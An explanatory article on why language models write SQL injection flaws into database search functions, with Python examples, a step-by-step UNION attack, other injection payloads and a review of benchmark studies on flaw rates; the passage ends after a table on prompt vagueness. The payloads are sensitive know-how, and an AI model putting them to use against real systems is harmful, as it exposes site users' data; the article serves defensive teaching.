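# Why language models write SQL injection flaws into database search functions, and how sampling temperature affects the rate

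## How does a search term become part of a database command?

SQL injection is a security flaw that lets text supplied by a user change the structure of a database command. Language models sometimes write it into programs when a person asks for something quite ordinary, such as "write a function that searches products by name". A shop's website might need that function behind its search box. The products sit in a database, and the function has to send the database a command in SQL, the language in which most databases take their commands. Here is one answer that a model could give, in the programming language Python:

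```python
def search_products(conn, term):
    sql = f"SELECT name, description FROM products WHERE name LIKE '%{term}%'"
    return conn.execute(sql).fetchall()
```

And here is another:

```python
def search_products(conn, term):
    sql = "SELECT name, description FROM products WHERE name LIKE ?"
    return conn.execute(sql, (f"%{term}%",)).fetchall()
```

In both functions, `conn` is an open connection to the database and `term` is whatever the visitor typed. The command retrieves the name and description of every product whose name matches a pattern. In a `LIKE` pattern, the percent sign matches any run of characters, so `'%lamp%'` matches every name containing "lamp". A visitor who types "lamp" gets the same list from either function.

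The first function builds the command by concatenation, which means joining or formatting strings so that the input becomes part of the command's text. The letter `f` before the quotation mark makes Python replace `{term}` with the visitor's words. When the command reaches the database, nothing in it marks where the programmer's text ends and the visitor's begins. The second function uses a parameterised query, a command with placeholders whose values are sent separately. The question mark is the placeholder, and the search term is passed to `execute()` as a second argument.

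The difference matters because a search term is untrusted input, which is any value that an outsider can choose. Some untrusted input is easy to overlook, such as the message number that a web program takes from a cookie in an example from MITRE's *CWE-89*. A cookie is a small piece of data that the visitor's browser stores and sends back. Anyone can edit one, but the programmer may have left the number unchecked because cookies seem out of the visitor's reach.

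The Common Weakness Enumeration, the standard catalogue of software weaknesses run by the American non-profit MITRE, lists SQL injection as CWE-89. By MITRE's definition, a program has this weakness when it builds a command from outside input without neutralising the characters that could alter the command. The first search function fits that definition. According to MITRE, an attacker who exploits the weakness may read private data, change or delete it, log in without a password or, in some set-ups, run programs on the server.

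### One attack, step by step

Suppose the same database has a table called `users`, with the columns `username` and `password`, and a visitor types this into the search box:

```
' UNION SELECT username, password FROM users --
```

The first function pastes the term between the two percent signs and sends the database the following command:

```sql
SELECT name, description FROM products WHERE name LIKE '%' UNION SELECT username, password FROM users --%'
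```

A database parses a command from left to right and applies SQL's grammar to every character, regardless of who typed it.

| Piece of the command | Who wrote it | How the database parses it |
|---|---|---|
| `SELECT name, description FROM products WHERE name LIKE '%` | the programmer | a query, then the start of a text string |
| `'` | the visitor | the end of that string, so the pattern is a bare `%`, which fits every name |
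| `UNION SELECT username, password FROM users` | the visitor | a second query, whose rows join those of the first |
| `--` | the visitor | the start of a comment |
| `%'` | the programmer | part of the comment, which the database skips |

The opening apostrophe does most of the damage. The programmer meant the string to end after the visitor's words, and the visitor ended it before them. Everything after that apostrophe counts as SQL. The two hyphens at the end deal with a leftover: without them, the programmer's own closing `%'` would break the grammar and the whole command would fail. (MySQL, a widely used database, wants a space after the hyphens, which an attacker simply adds.)

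`UNION` merges the results of two queries into one list, provided both return the same number of columns. Here both return two, so the function returns every product along with every username and password. The web page then prints the usernames where the product names should be and the passwords where the descriptions should be. An attacker can do this without seeing the code. They can find the right number of columns by trying one, two and then three. Table names such as `users` are easy to guess, and most databases keep a list of their own tables that a query can read. If the site stores passwords in scrambled form, as it should, the attacker gets the scrambled versions and can try to crack them at leisure.

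Other terms exploit the same gap. Python's documentation for `sqlite3`, the module that connects Python to the small database SQLite, carries an example under the comment "Never do this". In it the visitor types `' OR TRUE; --` and receives every row of a table of stocks. MITRE uses an item search that should show a user called wiley only his own items. After the visitor enters `name' OR 'a'='a`, the condition becomes:

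```sql
WHERE owner = 'wiley' AND itemname = 'name' OR 'a'='a'
```

SQL evaluates `AND` before `OR`, and `'a'='a'` is always true, so the search returns everyone's items. The command still contains a correctly written check on the owner, but the check no longer has any effect.

The best-known attack ends the first command with a semicolon and adds a destructive one, such as `DELETE FROM items`. Whether this works depends on the database and the software that connects to it. Python's `execute()` raises an error if the text holds more than one SQL statement, so a visitor could not append a `DELETE` this way in the first search function. The `UNION` attack would still work, because a `UNION` of two queries counts as a single statement.

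Now take the second function and the same search term. The command that reaches the database is the one the programmer typed, character for character, with its question mark. SQLite parses that text first and compiles it into a small internal program with an empty slot where the question mark stood. Only afterwards does the value go into the slot:

```
%' UNION SELECT username, password FROM users --%
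```

SQLite has finished parsing the command by then, so the apostrophe cannot close a quoted string and `UNION` is ordinary text. SQLite looks for products whose names contain the whole search term, finds none, and returns an empty list. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a non-profit foundation for software security, gives a similar example in which an attacker enters `tom' or '1'='1` as a login name. A parameterised query looks for a user with exactly that name.

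Some database drivers (the libraries that connect a programming language to a database) work differently. Psycopg 2, a driver for PostgreSQL databases, writes the values into the command and, according to Psycopg's *Basic module usage*, adds quotation marks where needed. The programmer's code looks the same, and the protection holds because the driver quotes the values every time, using rules that fit the database.

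### Why a search is harder than a lookup

Fetching one product by its number is about the easiest query to write safely. The command never changes and the value stands alone after an equals sign, so `WHERE id = ?` is enough. A programmer who instead pastes the number into the command's text can make that safe by first converting it to an integer, which cannot contain an apostrophe. OWASP accepts this kind of conversion for dates, numbers and true-or-false values.

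Visitors must be able to type any text into a search box. A bookshop's customers will search for O'Reilly, a legitimate name that contains an apostrophe, the character that closes a string in SQL. A program that strips the apostrophe then works with the wrong name. MITRE uses this example to show the limits of filtering. Unlike lookups, search functions also tend to match part of a name, let visitors combine filters, and let them choose the order of the results. A programmer can be tempted to build each of these features by pasting text into the command.

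**Partial matches.** Someone who knows about placeholders, and who has the pattern `'%lamp%'` in mind, may well write this:

```python
conn.execute("SELECT name, description FROM products WHERE name LIKE '%?%'", (term,))  # wrong
```

The placeholder is now inside quotation marks, so SQLite treats the question mark as ordinary text. SQLite allows a parameter to replace a literal, meaning a whole constant such as a number or a quoted string, and `'%?%'` is already one complete literal. The command therefore has no placeholders, but the program supplies one value, so Python raises an error. Psycopg's *Passing parameters to SQL queries* states the rule: "The placeholder must not be quoted".

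A placeholder inside quotation marks can also make the database silently store the wrong value, which is worse than an error. In the discussion thread *Parameter in SQL query being misinterpreted*, a programmer describes a query meant to store a time a variable number of seconds from now. The placeholder for that number was inside quotation marks. The driver replaced it with `$4`, its label for the fourth value, and the dollar sign was apparently lost. The database stored a time four seconds ahead, whatever number the program had supplied, and reported no error.

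The remedy is to join the percent signs to the value before binding it, which is to say before handing it over to fill the placeholder:

```python
pattern = f"%{term}%"
conn.execute("SELECT name, description FROM products WHERE name LIKE ?", (pattern,))
```

This code also formats a string with the visitor's words in it, but it is safe because the database receives the result as a value, separate from the text of the command. Writing `LIKE '%' || ? || '%'` also works in SQLite and PostgreSQL. The two vertical bars join the strings inside the database, and the question mark stands outside the quotation marks. In both versions, a percent sign or underscore that the visitor types still acts as a wildcard, so a search for "100%" also finds "1000 nails". This can produce unwanted results, but it is not SQL injection because the visitor cannot alter the command.

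The notation itself adds to the confusion. As the Python Software Foundation's *DB API FAQ* sets out, Python's database drivers differ in how they mark a placeholder: some use `?`, some `:name` and some `%s`. The last of these is also Python's own, much older code for pasting a value into a string. With such a driver, these two lines differ only in a percent sign and a comma:

```python
cur.execute("SELECT name FROM products WHERE id = %s" % (product_id,))  # concatenation
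cur.execute("SELECT name FROM products WHERE id = %s", (product_id,))   # parameterised query
```

When filters are optional, a visitor may search by any combination of name, category and maximum price, including none. That makes eight possible commands, so programmers usually assemble the command from parts instead of writing out all eight. This is safe only if every part that goes into the text is a fixed string from the program and every value goes into a separate list.

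```python
def search_products(conn, term=None, category=None, max_price=None):
    clauses, values = [], []
    if term:
        clauses.append("name LIKE ?")
        values.append(f"%{term}%")
    if category:
        clauses.append("category = ?")
        values.append(category)
    if max_price is not None:
        clauses.append("price <= ?")
        values.append(max_price)
    sql = "SELECT name, description FROM products"
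    if clauses:
        sql += " WHERE " + " AND ".join(clauses)
    return conn.execute(sql, values).fetchall()
```

The visitor's choices decide which fragments appear in the command, but none of the visitor's input becomes part of its text. A filter that accepts several categories at once works the same way, with one question mark for each category. A small change can remove this protection. If the category line becomes `clauses.append(f"category = '{category}'")` and the line below it is deleted, the function still returns the right products and the other two filters stay safe, but the category filter is open to SQL injection.

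A placeholder cannot supply the name of a sort column or table. It stands for a value, while these names are part of the command's structure, which the database needs before it can compile the command. If `ORDER BY ?` is given the value "price", SQLite sorts by the constant word "price", which is the same for every row, so the list comes back in no particular order and without an error. For a table name, Psycopg's documentation warns that the driver will quote the name as if it were a text value, which produces invalid SQL.

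So the name has to go into the text, and the question is where it comes from. OWASP recommends mapping whatever the visitor sends to a list of names that the programmer has written down, and turning the sort direction into a true-or-false value that picks between two fixed words:

```python
TABLES = {"current": "products", "archive": "archived_products"}
COLUMNS = {"name": "name", "price": "price", "newest": "created_at"}

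def list_products(conn, source, sort, descending):
    table = TABLES[source]      # any other word raises an error
    column = COLUMNS[sort]
    direction = "DESC" if descending else "ASC"
    sql = f"SELECT name, description FROM {table} ORDER BY {column} {direction}"
    return conn.execute(sql).fetchall()
```

The last step looks just like the unsafe search function, including the `f` before the quotation mark, but it is safe because only words from the two lists and the two directions can reach it. When a program cannot know the names in advance, Psycopg's `sql.Identifier` can quote them by the rules for names. According to its documentation, a program that fails to escape a name "will usually work", but it can break when a name contains unusual characters or be exploited by an attacker.

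SQL injection flaws still occur in sort columns. In February 2026 the public vulnerability database GCVE recorded a critical one, CVE-2026-25513, in the `ORDER BY` clause of FacturaScripts, an open-source program for running a business. An attacker cannot put a `UNION` directly after `ORDER BY`, but SQL allows a conditional expression in place of a column name. The expression could, for instance, sort by name if the administrator's password starts with "a" and by price if it does not. The order of the results then shows whether the guess was right, and the attacker can work out the whole password by repeating the test with other guesses.

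### Why ordinary tests pass

A functional test calls a function with some input and compares the result with the expected one. For a product search, a tester might add a few products to a database, search for "lamp", and check that the lamps come back and the chairs do not. Further tests might cover a term that matches nothing, an empty term, and capital letters. The concatenated and parameterised functions pass all these tests with identical results, because they differ only on input that contains SQL's own punctuation. Trying similar terms in the search box by hand doesn't reveal the difference either.

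The two functions behave differently when a search term contains an apostrophe. MITRE notes that the query in its item search works correctly only if the name has no apostrophe. In a search for O'Reilly, the apostrophe ends the string after the O, and the leftover `Reilly%'` causes a syntax error because it is not valid SQL. Testing with such a name would therefore reveal the flaw as a crash, but not as a security hole. A programmer who takes it for a formatting problem may double every apostrophe, which is how SQL writes an apostrophe inside a string. This stops the crash but does not protect values outside quotation marks, such as prices. OWASP strongly discourages relying on this kind of escaping because it depends on the particular database and cannot cover every case.

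### A flaw from the 1990s

The weakness of that repair was documented early. In December 1998 the hacker magazine *Phrack* published *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, by a security researcher known as rain.forest.puppy (1998). The article is one of the earliest public descriptions of the attack, though it doesn't use the term SQL injection and instead describes piggybacking commands onto a program's own. Its main example is a web page that searches for phone numbers by name. The page's code, written in ASP, Microsoft's system for web pages at the time, joined the start of a query, the visitor's input and a closing apostrophe, as the first Python function does. Entering `rfp' select * from table1 --` closed the string, added a second query and commented out the rest.

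rain.forest.puppy also looked at an older Microsoft format, IDC, which did double the apostrophes in a visitor's input. He got around it by searching the phone book in the other direction, from number to name. A number needs no quotation marks in SQL, so there was no string to break out of. The attacker needed no login for the database either, because the added command ran under the login that the web page already used. Microsoft, by his account, replied that none of this was a problem. His advice at the end of the article, after some recommendations on quoting and on checking that numbers are numbers, was to keep raw SQL out of web programs and pass the visitor's input as parameters. That is still the standard remedy, 28 years later.

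SQL injection is still common long after a remedy became available. MITRE's latest yearly ranking, the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, places it second, up from third the year before and behind only cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker plant code in a web page. MITRE based the ranking on 39,080 entries in the CVE list, the public register of vulnerabilities in particular products. A higher rank does not necessarily mean more known exploitation. The ranking counts only four SQL injection entries among the vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, compared with twenty for the injection of operating-system commands, which ranks ninth.

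CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, found that injection is one of a small group of avoidable coding errors that account for a disproportionate share of real attacks year after year (Zorz, 2026, *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*). CISA attributes their persistence to the culture of software companies, since the technical solutions have existed for a long time. Programmers have been publishing both forms of the query for decades, and language models learn from text that contains both.

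### How a model writes the function

A language model writes either version one token at a time. A token is a word or part of one, or in code a piece such as `SELECT` or an opening quotation mark. At each step, the model uses the request and everything written so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token and adds it to the text. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. The concatenated and parameterised search functions are identical up to `sql =`, where one continues with `f"` and the other with a plain quotation mark, so a single pick can determine which version the model writes. This procedure doesn't check the finished function for security, so that has to be done separately. A static analyser looks for flaws by reading code without running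 it, in this case by tracing whether untrusted input can end up in the text of a command. An exploit test runs the program, sends it an attack such as the `UNION` term, and checks whether the attack works, for example whether usernames come back among the products.

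## How often do current models write this flaw?

Tests that count SQL injection separately range from one that found it in none of 52 programs to one that found it in all 27 JavaScript samples. Many widely quoted figures are of little help because they combine SQL injection with other flaws.

The best known of these figures dates from 2021, when Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) reports that they used 89 programming scenarios covering 18 kinds of weakness, and that about 40% of Copilot's suggestions were vulnerable. Only some of the scenarios involved SQL, so the 40% does not measure how often Copilot wrote an unsafe query.

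Blain and Noiseux, who founded the security company Cobalt AI, also report a combined figure. They gave seven models 100 prompts about SQL queries, file paths and operating-system commands, and their company's analyser flagged 56% of the results. They attacked one of the flagged SQL programs and extracted every record from a test database, including a made-up credit card number. The attack confirms one flaw, but the combined figure is consistent with almost any rate for SQL alone.

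### Filling in a missing query

Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) contains the longest series of measurements for SQL injection specifically. Veracode sells security tools, including the static analyser it used to judge the code, so it benefits when customers worry about AI-written code.

Veracode gives each model 80 functions, each with part of the code replaced by a comment describing what that part should do. Twenty of the tasks require an SQL query, five each in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python. The instructions don't mention security. Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) prints a sample task in Python. The function already opens the database and returns the results. According to the comment, the missing code should select all columns from the `users` table where the `id` matches the one supplied, which the program reads from the keyboard further down. The model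 only has to add a line or two to write and run the query.

On average, models passed 83% of the SQL tasks and wrote the flaw in about 17%. Veracode found that the pass rate rose until around late 2024 and has stayed essentially flat since. Models did far worse on cross-site scripting (15% passed) and on log injection (12%), a flaw that lets an attacker forge entries in a program's log. Those two flaws lower the overall pass rate to 56%. Using the overall failure rate of 44% for SQL injection would overstate the rate by a factor of about two and a half.

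The 83% is probably somewhat lower than the SQL pass rate that recent models have held since late 2024. The overall pass rate of 56% is the average of the 11 newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The pass rates for the four separate flaws average only 49%, so they seem to include older models from a series of more than 100 that goes back to 2023. Veracode does not give an SQL figure for each model.

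Veracode checks that the code compiles but not that it works. It therefore counts a query built by concatenation as a flaw even if the query fetches the wrong rows, and it counts a program that never runs a query as secure. Veracode inspected a small sample by hand and found that programs that never run a query were extremely rare.

### Asking for the whole function

Most people ask a model for a whole function rather than giving it a partly written one to complete. Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns*, came closer to this by sending nine models 31 programming tasks phrased as ordinary requests, with no mention of security. All nine were open-weight models, which means anyone can download and run them. Rashidi compared their code with answers to similar questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other.

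Four of the tasks involved a database: one each in Python, JavaScript and Go, and one in Spring, a Java framework. None of the 52 model answers contained concatenation, compared with 2 of the 16 from Stack Overflow (12%). In the three tasks outside Spring, 35 of the 40 model answers used a parameterised query (88%), as did 4 of the 8 from Stack Overflow. All four of those were in Python. The other five model answers were not necessarily unsafe, as they may include three Go answers that used a library that writes the SQL for the programmer. In the Spring task, every model used the framework's own database tools.

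These are small numbers. If models wrote the flaw 5% of the time, there would still be about a 7% chance that none of 52 independent answers contained it. The answers weren't fully independent, since they came from a few models responding repeatedly to the same four prompts. The Stack Overflow answers tend to be old, because an answer collects votes over many years, so they are a poor guide to how programmers write queries now.

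Rashidi also used text patterns to recognise concatenation. A pattern can find a `SELECT` statement with a variable pasted into it, but it can miss a command that a program assembles in several steps, such as the one in the earlier search function with one unsafe category filter. The published example of a Python answer fetches a user by username, a simple lookup rather than a search.

In the same study, seven models each received four short programs containing SQL injection and an instruction to fix the vulnerability. In 27 of the 28 attempts, they replaced the unsafe pattern with a safe one, so these models can evidently write the safe form.

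### Building a whole application

Exploit tests give firmer evidence because they show that an attack works. In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models to write complete backends, the server side of a web application, which usually uses a database. The 392 tasks covered 28 applications, each in 14 programming frameworks across six languages. Programs that passed functional tests were then tested with attacks that security experts had written for each application. At least one attack succeeded against about half of the working programs, but this figure again combines all types of flaw, and the models date from early 2025 or before.

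A follow-up, *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), reports results for SQL injection separately. It used GPT-5 to write new functional tests and attacks for the 28 applications, and then to design 40 more applications with their own tests. It evaluated 14 models, the newest of which were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For each application, it gives the share of working programs that withstood each kind of attack.

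Across the 27 applications tested for SQL injection, 97 of 2,706 programs (3.6%) were vulnerable. This count excludes a service that compiles code, because its entry appears to concern a different flaw. Other flaws were far more common. On the 40 new applications, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a working program in 83% of tasks, but one that also withstood every attack in only 36%, so more than half of its working programs had some exploitable flaw.

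The SQL injection rate also varied a good deal between applications:

| Application | Working programs | Open to SQL injection |
|---|---|---|
| Shop overview | 63 | 0 |
| Product catalogue | 58 | 1 (2%) |
| Recipes | 122 | 5 (4%) |
| Task board with filters | 65 | 4 (6%) |
| Budget ledger that users can query | 98 | 28 (29%) |
| The 22 others | 2,300 | 59 (3%) |

The budget ledger accounts for 28 of the 97 vulnerable programs. Without it, the rate falls to 2.6%. Judging by its name, the ledger lets users choose what to search for, which would tempt a programmer to build the query by joining pieces of text. The task board, where users can filter tasks, also has an above-average rate. Two applications are too few to show that filters and free-form queries cause the flaw, but they fit the reasons a search is harder to write safely than a lookup.

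The true rate may be higher, because an exploit test finds only the flaws that its attacks can reach. Von Arx and colleagues had GPT-5 write three sets of attacks for the original 28 applications, one each from example programs in Python, JavaScript and Go. When all three sets were run on the same programs, the Python-based attacks found SQL injection in 1% of working programs and the other two found it in 0%, after rounding. These percentages include applications that have no SQL test. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) states that an attack script in this benchmark can check for several flaws but reports only the first one it finds. This could also lower the measured rate.

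### Do coding agents do better?

In the tests so far, a model without tools wrote its answer in a single response. Many programmers now use a coding agent instead, which is a language model that reads files, runs code and edits a project over many steps. An agent can run its own program, so it may catch a flaw before it finishes.

von Arx and colleagues compared the two on the 28 original applications. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as bare models, with a general instruction to follow best practices for security, and then inside the agent programs Claude Code and Codex, with an instruction to write tests for correctness and security. They judged the results with both the experts' tests and the ones written by GPT-5. Their scores count all flaws together, and from them one can work out how many of the working programs were exploitable:

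| Model and tests | Bare: working | Bare: exploitable share of these | Agent: working | Agent: exploitable share of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, experts' tests | 80% | 13% | 81% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5's tests | 78% | 31% | 77% | 36% |
| GPT-5, experts' tests | 57% | 9% | 74% | 20% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5's tests | 62% | 23% | 75% | 24% |

GPT-5 wrote many more working programs as an agent, including more that were also secure. But the agent's working programs were no safer than the bare model's, and by the experts' tests they were clearly less safe. The different instructions may explain part of this. GPT-5 may also have completed some harder applications only as an agent, and those could offer more openings for attack.

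Sun and colleagues tested whether newer agents copy flaws from code that is already in the project. They ran agents using Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 on 24 applications from the same benchmark, 19 of which include a test for SQL injection. When neighbouring folders contained unrelated applications with security flaws, the share of new programs that worked and withstood all attacks fell by 3.4 percentage points on average. The share rose by 4.4 points when the neighbouring applications were secure.

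They also tried neighbours with one kind of flaw at a time and told the agents to follow the existing style. The three flaws that spread most were badly protected passwords, access to files outside the permitted folder, and cross-site scripting, so SQL injection was not among them. For individual flaws, Sun and colleagues report only how much the rate changed, not the rate itself, so these agents' SQL injection rate can't be compared with the 3.6%. They tested two even newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, only on memory errors in C and C++.

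### Why the figures disagree

Veracode's failure rate of 17% is almost five times the 3.6% from the exploit tests. The two tests differ in several ways, and nobody has varied these one at a time, so we don't know how much each difference contributes to the gap.

One difference is the task. Veracode chose functions that have both a safe and an unsafe solution, and deliberately removed most of the context. It also limited the number of variable names that would reveal where a value came from. When a model writes an entire web backend, the task makes it clear that strangers will send requests to the backend, which may make safe queries more likely. But the model also has many more queries to write, and one unsafe query makes the whole program vulnerable.

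The measured rates also depend on which models were tested. Veracode's average seems to give an old, small model the same weight as a new, large one. The exploit tests count only working programs, and weak models produce few of those. With one set of tests for the original 28 applications, von Arx and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a working program in 81% of tasks, and Qwen2.5 7B, a small Alibaba model, in 5%. Their 3.6% therefore reflects mainly the stronger models.

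Programming languages differ as well, although the evidence for SQL injection is thin. Veracode found an average pass rate of 30% in Java and between 57% and 63% in the other three languages, but these figures combine four flaws, and it doesn't report SQL injection by language. None of Rashidi's Java answers used concatenation, but they all used Spring, which handles much of the database work. The security company IOActive found the flaw in all 27 of its JavaScript SQL samples, in a test that also varied the temperature.

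Finally, the detectors measure different things. A static analyser can report a flaw that no attack would exploit, an exploit test counts only successful attacks, and Rashidi's patterns count code written in a certain way. Each method has its own false alarms and misses, so the three could give different rates for the same programs.

### What to expect from a request for a search function

These studies measured averages over many prompts. None measured the flaw rate for one plain request for a function that searches a database. The flaw rate is the share of working programs generated from one prompt, at stated settings, that contain SQL injection, and it is the figure that matters to someone making this request.

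A flaw rate of a few per cent is a reasonable first guess for a capable model from 2025 or 2026. Rashidi's 52 clean answers are consistent with that, and the rate was between 0% and about 6% in 25 of the 27 applications that von Arx and colleagues tested. Veracode's higher figure is less relevant because its tasks are unlike a plain request and its average seems to include much older models. The newest models may do better than a few per cent, but their published test results don't list SQL injection separately.

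The guess could also be far too low for a particular prompt, as the budget ledger shows. The risk is probably greater if the user also requests optional filters or a choice of sort order, since the model then has to assemble the SQL command from parts.

A rate of a few per cent is easy to overlook. If a prompt produces the flaw 3% of the time, someone who tries it ten times has about a 74% chance of getting only safe functions, and may well conclude that the model never writes the flaw.

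## Why does a model that knows the safe form write the unsafe one?

A model that writes a safe query in 97 attempts out of 100 has learned how to write one, so a lack of training can't explain the other three. That explanation is more likely when a prompt produces the flaw nearly every time, and the remedy is then more training. But the model may instead have learned the rule, with nothing in the request or the surrounding code leading it to apply the rule. In that case, a better prompt or having the model review its own code may help.

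A language model "knows" the safe form if it can pass a test such as writing a parameterised query on request, repairing an unsafe query, or pointing out the flaw in a piece of code.

### Do models know the rule?

By that standard, most models know the safe form. The best evidence on SQL injection itself is Rashidi's repair test, in which models fixed the flaw almost every time. But the instruction mentioned a vulnerability, so the test doesn't show that they would have found the flaw on their own.

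Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested knowledge and practice separately. They wrote 6,382 questions about the secure-coding rules published by OWASP and by CERT, another standard catalogue. Then they examined programs that models and agents wrote for BaxBench and for CWEval, a set of smaller tasks, each with a test of whether the code works and another for a particular flaw. Models scored far above chance on the questions but did much worse at writing programs that both worked and were secure. Part of that gap is unrelated to security, because many of the BaxBench programs didn't run at all.

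Patir and colleagues found working programs that were open to attack and showed no sign of the relevant rule, as we would expect if a model had the knowledge but didn't use it. Other programs seemed to follow the rule but still let the attack through, which suggests that the model's knowledge was too shallow for that case. Systems that answered more questions correctly also tended to write more secure code, so knowledge probably matters to some extent, although a more capable model would probably do better at both anyway.

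Blain and Noiseux gave 89 flawed programs back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 (79%) as vulnerable. This is only supporting evidence, because most of the flaws were arithmetic errors in C. The figure also covers only flawed programs, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%.

A model's internal state can also distinguish secure code from insecure code. A model represents each token it processes as a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that one direction in this space of numbers corresponds to the security of code. In a Python example, the representations of tokens in the secure function pointed strongly along that direction, and those in the insecure function pointed against it. This alone doesn't show that the distinction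 affects which token comes next.

### What the training data contain

Models learn both the safe and unsafe forms of the query in the first stage of training, when they are trained to predict the next token in a huge body of text, much of it public code. This teaches them to reproduce the mix of safe and unsafe queries in that text.

Take the token after `sql =` in the two search functions. It is a choice point, the token at which a program being written can still go on to either a safe or an unsafe query. Suppose the training data contain 100 functions that look alike up to the choice point, and that 20 of them continue with concatenation and 80 with a parameterised query. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the unsafe continuation. For each function, training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next.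 The average penalty over the 100 functions is:

```
penalty = −0.2 × ln(p) − 0.8 × ln(1 − p)
```

The penalty is lowest where its derivative is zero, which is where 0.2/*p* equals 0.8/(1 − *p*). That gives *p* = 0.2, the share of unsafe functions in the data, and a penalty of 0.50. A model that gave the unsafe continuation only a 1% chance would incur a penalty of 0.93, so this stage of training discourages a model from being much safer than its data.

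Scans show that public code contains many unsafe queries. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran three static analysers over about 150,000 Python files from GitHub. The analysers reported 42,753 flaws in 26,147 files, about one file in six. SQL injection accounted for 15% of the reports, about 6,400, second only to cross-site scripting at 18%.

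We can't calculate the real counterpart of the 20% in the example from these reports, because we would also need a count of the safe queries. Some of the reports will also be false alarms. *Taught by the Flawed* (Xia and Alalfi, 2025) scanned 113,811 Python functions and flagged only 6%. It used a single analyser and examined separate functions instead of whole files, which probably explains part of the difference.

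Tutorials have taught the flaw too, including in search functions. In *Leveraging Flawed Tutorials for Seeding Large-Scale Web Vulnerability Discovery*, Unruh, Shastry and colleagues (2017) reviewed the first five Google results for each of six phrases, such as "php search form". Six of the 30 tutorials contained SQL injection flaws. One showed how to search blog posts by title with the condition `post_title like '%$title%'`, in which the language PHP replaces `$title` with the visitor's words. The unsafe Python search function builds its query the same way.

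Unruh and colleagues then searched 64,415 PHP projects on GitHub for code resembling the flawed tutorials. They confirmed 117 flaws, about 80% of them SQL injection. Eight of the flaws were copied from a single tutorial. Training data that included the tutorial and all eight copies would contain its query nine times, unless the model's developers removed the duplicates. Most of the flaws were in little-known projects, while better-known ones consistently used newer and safer database interfaces. The mix of safe and unsafe code that a model learns therefore depends on which projects its developers select.

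The evidence from Stack Overflow is less specific. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (2025) repeats an older scan of the site's code snippets with newer data. The number flagged for code injection rose from 2,319 to 5,734, even though the total number of snippets that met the selection criteria more than halved. The label isn't specific to SQL, so the rise may not reflect more unsafe queries. The study also confirmed an earlier finding that high-reputation users are as likely as others to post insecure code.

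All these studies describe code that a model might learn from. To test the effect of such code, Xia and Alalfi trained two copies of a small model, CodeT5, in the same way. One copy learned from all the functions in their collection, and the other only from those that the analyser had passed. They then asked both for a function that checks whether a username exists in a database. The copy trained on everything pasted the username into the command:

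```
WHERE username = '{0}'".format(username)
```

The copy trained on filtered code used question marks as placeholders.

We would expect this result if training data were a cause, but it comes from one prompt. Each copy received the prompt three times and gave the same answer every time, and neither answer worked without corrections. The filtered copy wrote the condition `username = ?` repeatedly. Both copies had also started from a model already trained on other code, so neither was free of that code's influence. Xia and Alalfi call the evidence weak.

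Models passed most of Veracode's SQL tasks, and in Rashidi's study they avoided concatenation more consistently than the Stack Overflow answers did. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, therefore goes too far for SQL injection when it concludes that insecure patterns are so common in public code that a model's most likely output is working but insecure code.

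One likely reason is that later training doesn't necessarily favour the safe query. After the first stage, developers train the model further with examples of good answers and rewards for good results, which changes the probabilities at many choice points. If the reward depends only on whether the code passes functional tests, the safe and unsafe search functions both get the full reward.

### What the request leaves out

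Someone who asks for a function that searches products by name has described what it should do for an honest visitor, without mentioning attackers or even that strangers will choose the search term. The safe and unsafe versions both satisfy that request. A programmer who needed the function for a private script might not care which version they got, and the request gives a model no information about whether the function is for such a script.

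Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can check whether it mentions security. *SecReason* (2026) reports such a check on CWEval. Depending on the model, 13% to 36% of the working programs failed their security test, and 17% to 67% of these flawed programs came with reasoning that contained security terms. For every model, then, at least a third of the flawed programs came with reasoning that contained no such term, as one would expect if the request had not prompted the model to consider security.

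In the remaining cases, the models mentioned security in their reasoning but still wrote a flawed program. They drafted their code early in the reasoning, so later remarks about security may have had little effect on it. The measure is also crude, because it counts any mention of a security term, however brief or irrelevant.

A more direct test is to add a sentence about security to an otherwise identical request. When Sun and colleagues did this with three coding agents, the share of web applications that both worked and were secure rose substantially for all three. The sentence only asked the agents to follow best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities. It didn't explain how to write a safe query or prevent any other flaw, so the agents must already have known how to make the improvement.

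A request can also be vague about the task itself. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this leads to more flaws. The team designed 165 Python tasks around 33 kinds of flaw and wrote four prompts for each task. These range from one that reads like an expert engineer's, with precise inputs and outputs, to one that reads like a beginner's, with missing details and sometimes contradictory demands. None of the prompts mentions security. Ten models wrote programs from the prompts, and an automated system compared the working ones with experts' checklists for each flaw.

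Overall, vaguer prompts led to more flaws, but the results differed greatly between groups of flaws:

| Share of working programs with a flaw | Clearest prompts | Fairly clear | Fairly vague | Vaguest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 13.6% | 15.0% | 27.8% | 49.8% |
| Handling of errors and unusual conditions | 23.1% | 26.9% | 32.7% | 58.6% |
| Neutralising input (the group that covers injection) | 31.3% | 32.6% | 27.1% | 30.8% |

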